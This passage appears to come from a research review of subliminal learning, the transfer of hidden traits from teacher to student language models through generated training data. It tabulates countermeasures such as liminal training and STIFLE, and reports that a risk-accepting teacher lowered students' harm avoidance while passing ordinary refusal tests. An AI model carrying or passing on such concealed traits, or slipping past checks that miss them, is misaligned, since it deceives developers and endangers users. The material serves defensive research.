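The table compares several countermeasures. In the first four rows, the effect is the gap in harm avoidance between students of Tang and Yen's two Qwen teachers. In the next two rows, it is the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, and in the last row, it is accuracy on digits.

| Countermeasure | Student and data | Effect without | Effect with |
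|---|---|---|---|
| Not training on divergence tokens | Granite 4.1 8B, science answers | 23.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Not training on divergence tokens | Qwen2.5 7B, science answers | 27.7 points | 19.6 points |
| Rewriting by Ministral 8B | Granite 4.1 8B, science answers | 23.5 points | 14.7 points |
| Rewriting by Granite 4.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, science answers | 27.7 points | 26.5 points |
| Liminal training | Five models, number sequences | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
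| Liminal training | Five models, mathematics solutions | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Liminal training | Digit network, noise images | 55.3% | 49.0% |

Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not noticeably narrow the gap, so the divergence tokens carry part of the signal. But finding them requires a second teacher with a contrasting trait, which a developer who doesn't suspect a trait won't have.

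Rewriting by another model is easier, but it left a significant gap in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The rewriter can also influence the student. When Granite rewrote answers from the unmodified Qwen3 teacher, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance rose 18.6 points above its level before training.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, developed liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its original predictions. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then falls to zero. The models still gained an average of 22.2 points on GSM8K, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, though Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less. Kitkana and Arora found that the penalty mostly delayed the transfer in the digit network.

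Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, doesn't require the developer to know the trait. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and looks for a change that is nearly the same each time. Skills should vary with the task, while a hidden trait should not. If Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated trait direction is

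$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction and by 2, 8 and 5 along an independent skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, removing the direction found this way eliminated the animal preference with almost no loss of task performance. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a developer identify the trait. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, created with the same system prompt for every dataset, so the method might miss a trait that appears only in some situations.

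In Tang and Yen's experiments, later safety training helped but did not remove the difference. After preference training on general safety data, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 39.3% of scenarios if it had learned from the risk-accepting teacher and in 52.1% if it had learned from the original Qwen3.

### How much this matters in practice

The risk is probably greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version with the same base. Many public instruction sets pair different base models. Alpaca, for instance, used data from an OpenAI model to train LLaMA, so a hidden preference like those in the number experiments would be unlikely to transfer. However, Tang and Yen's results give reason to doubt that using a different base model offers full protection.

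The experiments also use conditions that favour transfer more than ordinary instruction tuning does. Their data usually comes from a single teacher with a deliberately strong trait, while a large instruction set mixes several models' responses with human writing. According to a Nature Asia press release, the traits in Cloud and colleagues' study, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple. Askin and colleagues and Tang and Yen studied more serious traits, but they trained LoRA adapters. Updating all of a model's parameters might produce a smaller effect or none, but developers would need to test this with harmful traits before relying on it.

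### Recording which model wrote the data

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model directly for undesirable traits, but they did not test how well this works. Such records would at least show which examples came from a model with the same base as the student, and let a developer remove a teacher's examples if a problem was found later. STIFLE also requires these records, because it compares datasets from one teacher. The records should also name any model that rewrote or scored the responses, since both kinds of model can pass on traits.

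Testing the teacher reveals a harmful trait only if the tests cover the behaviour it affects. Tang and Yen's risk-accepting Qwen3 avoided harm in 24.9% of ManagerBench scenarios, compared with 50.6% for the original model, but it complied with openly harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who checked only whether the teacher refused such requests would have found nothing unusual and used its answers.
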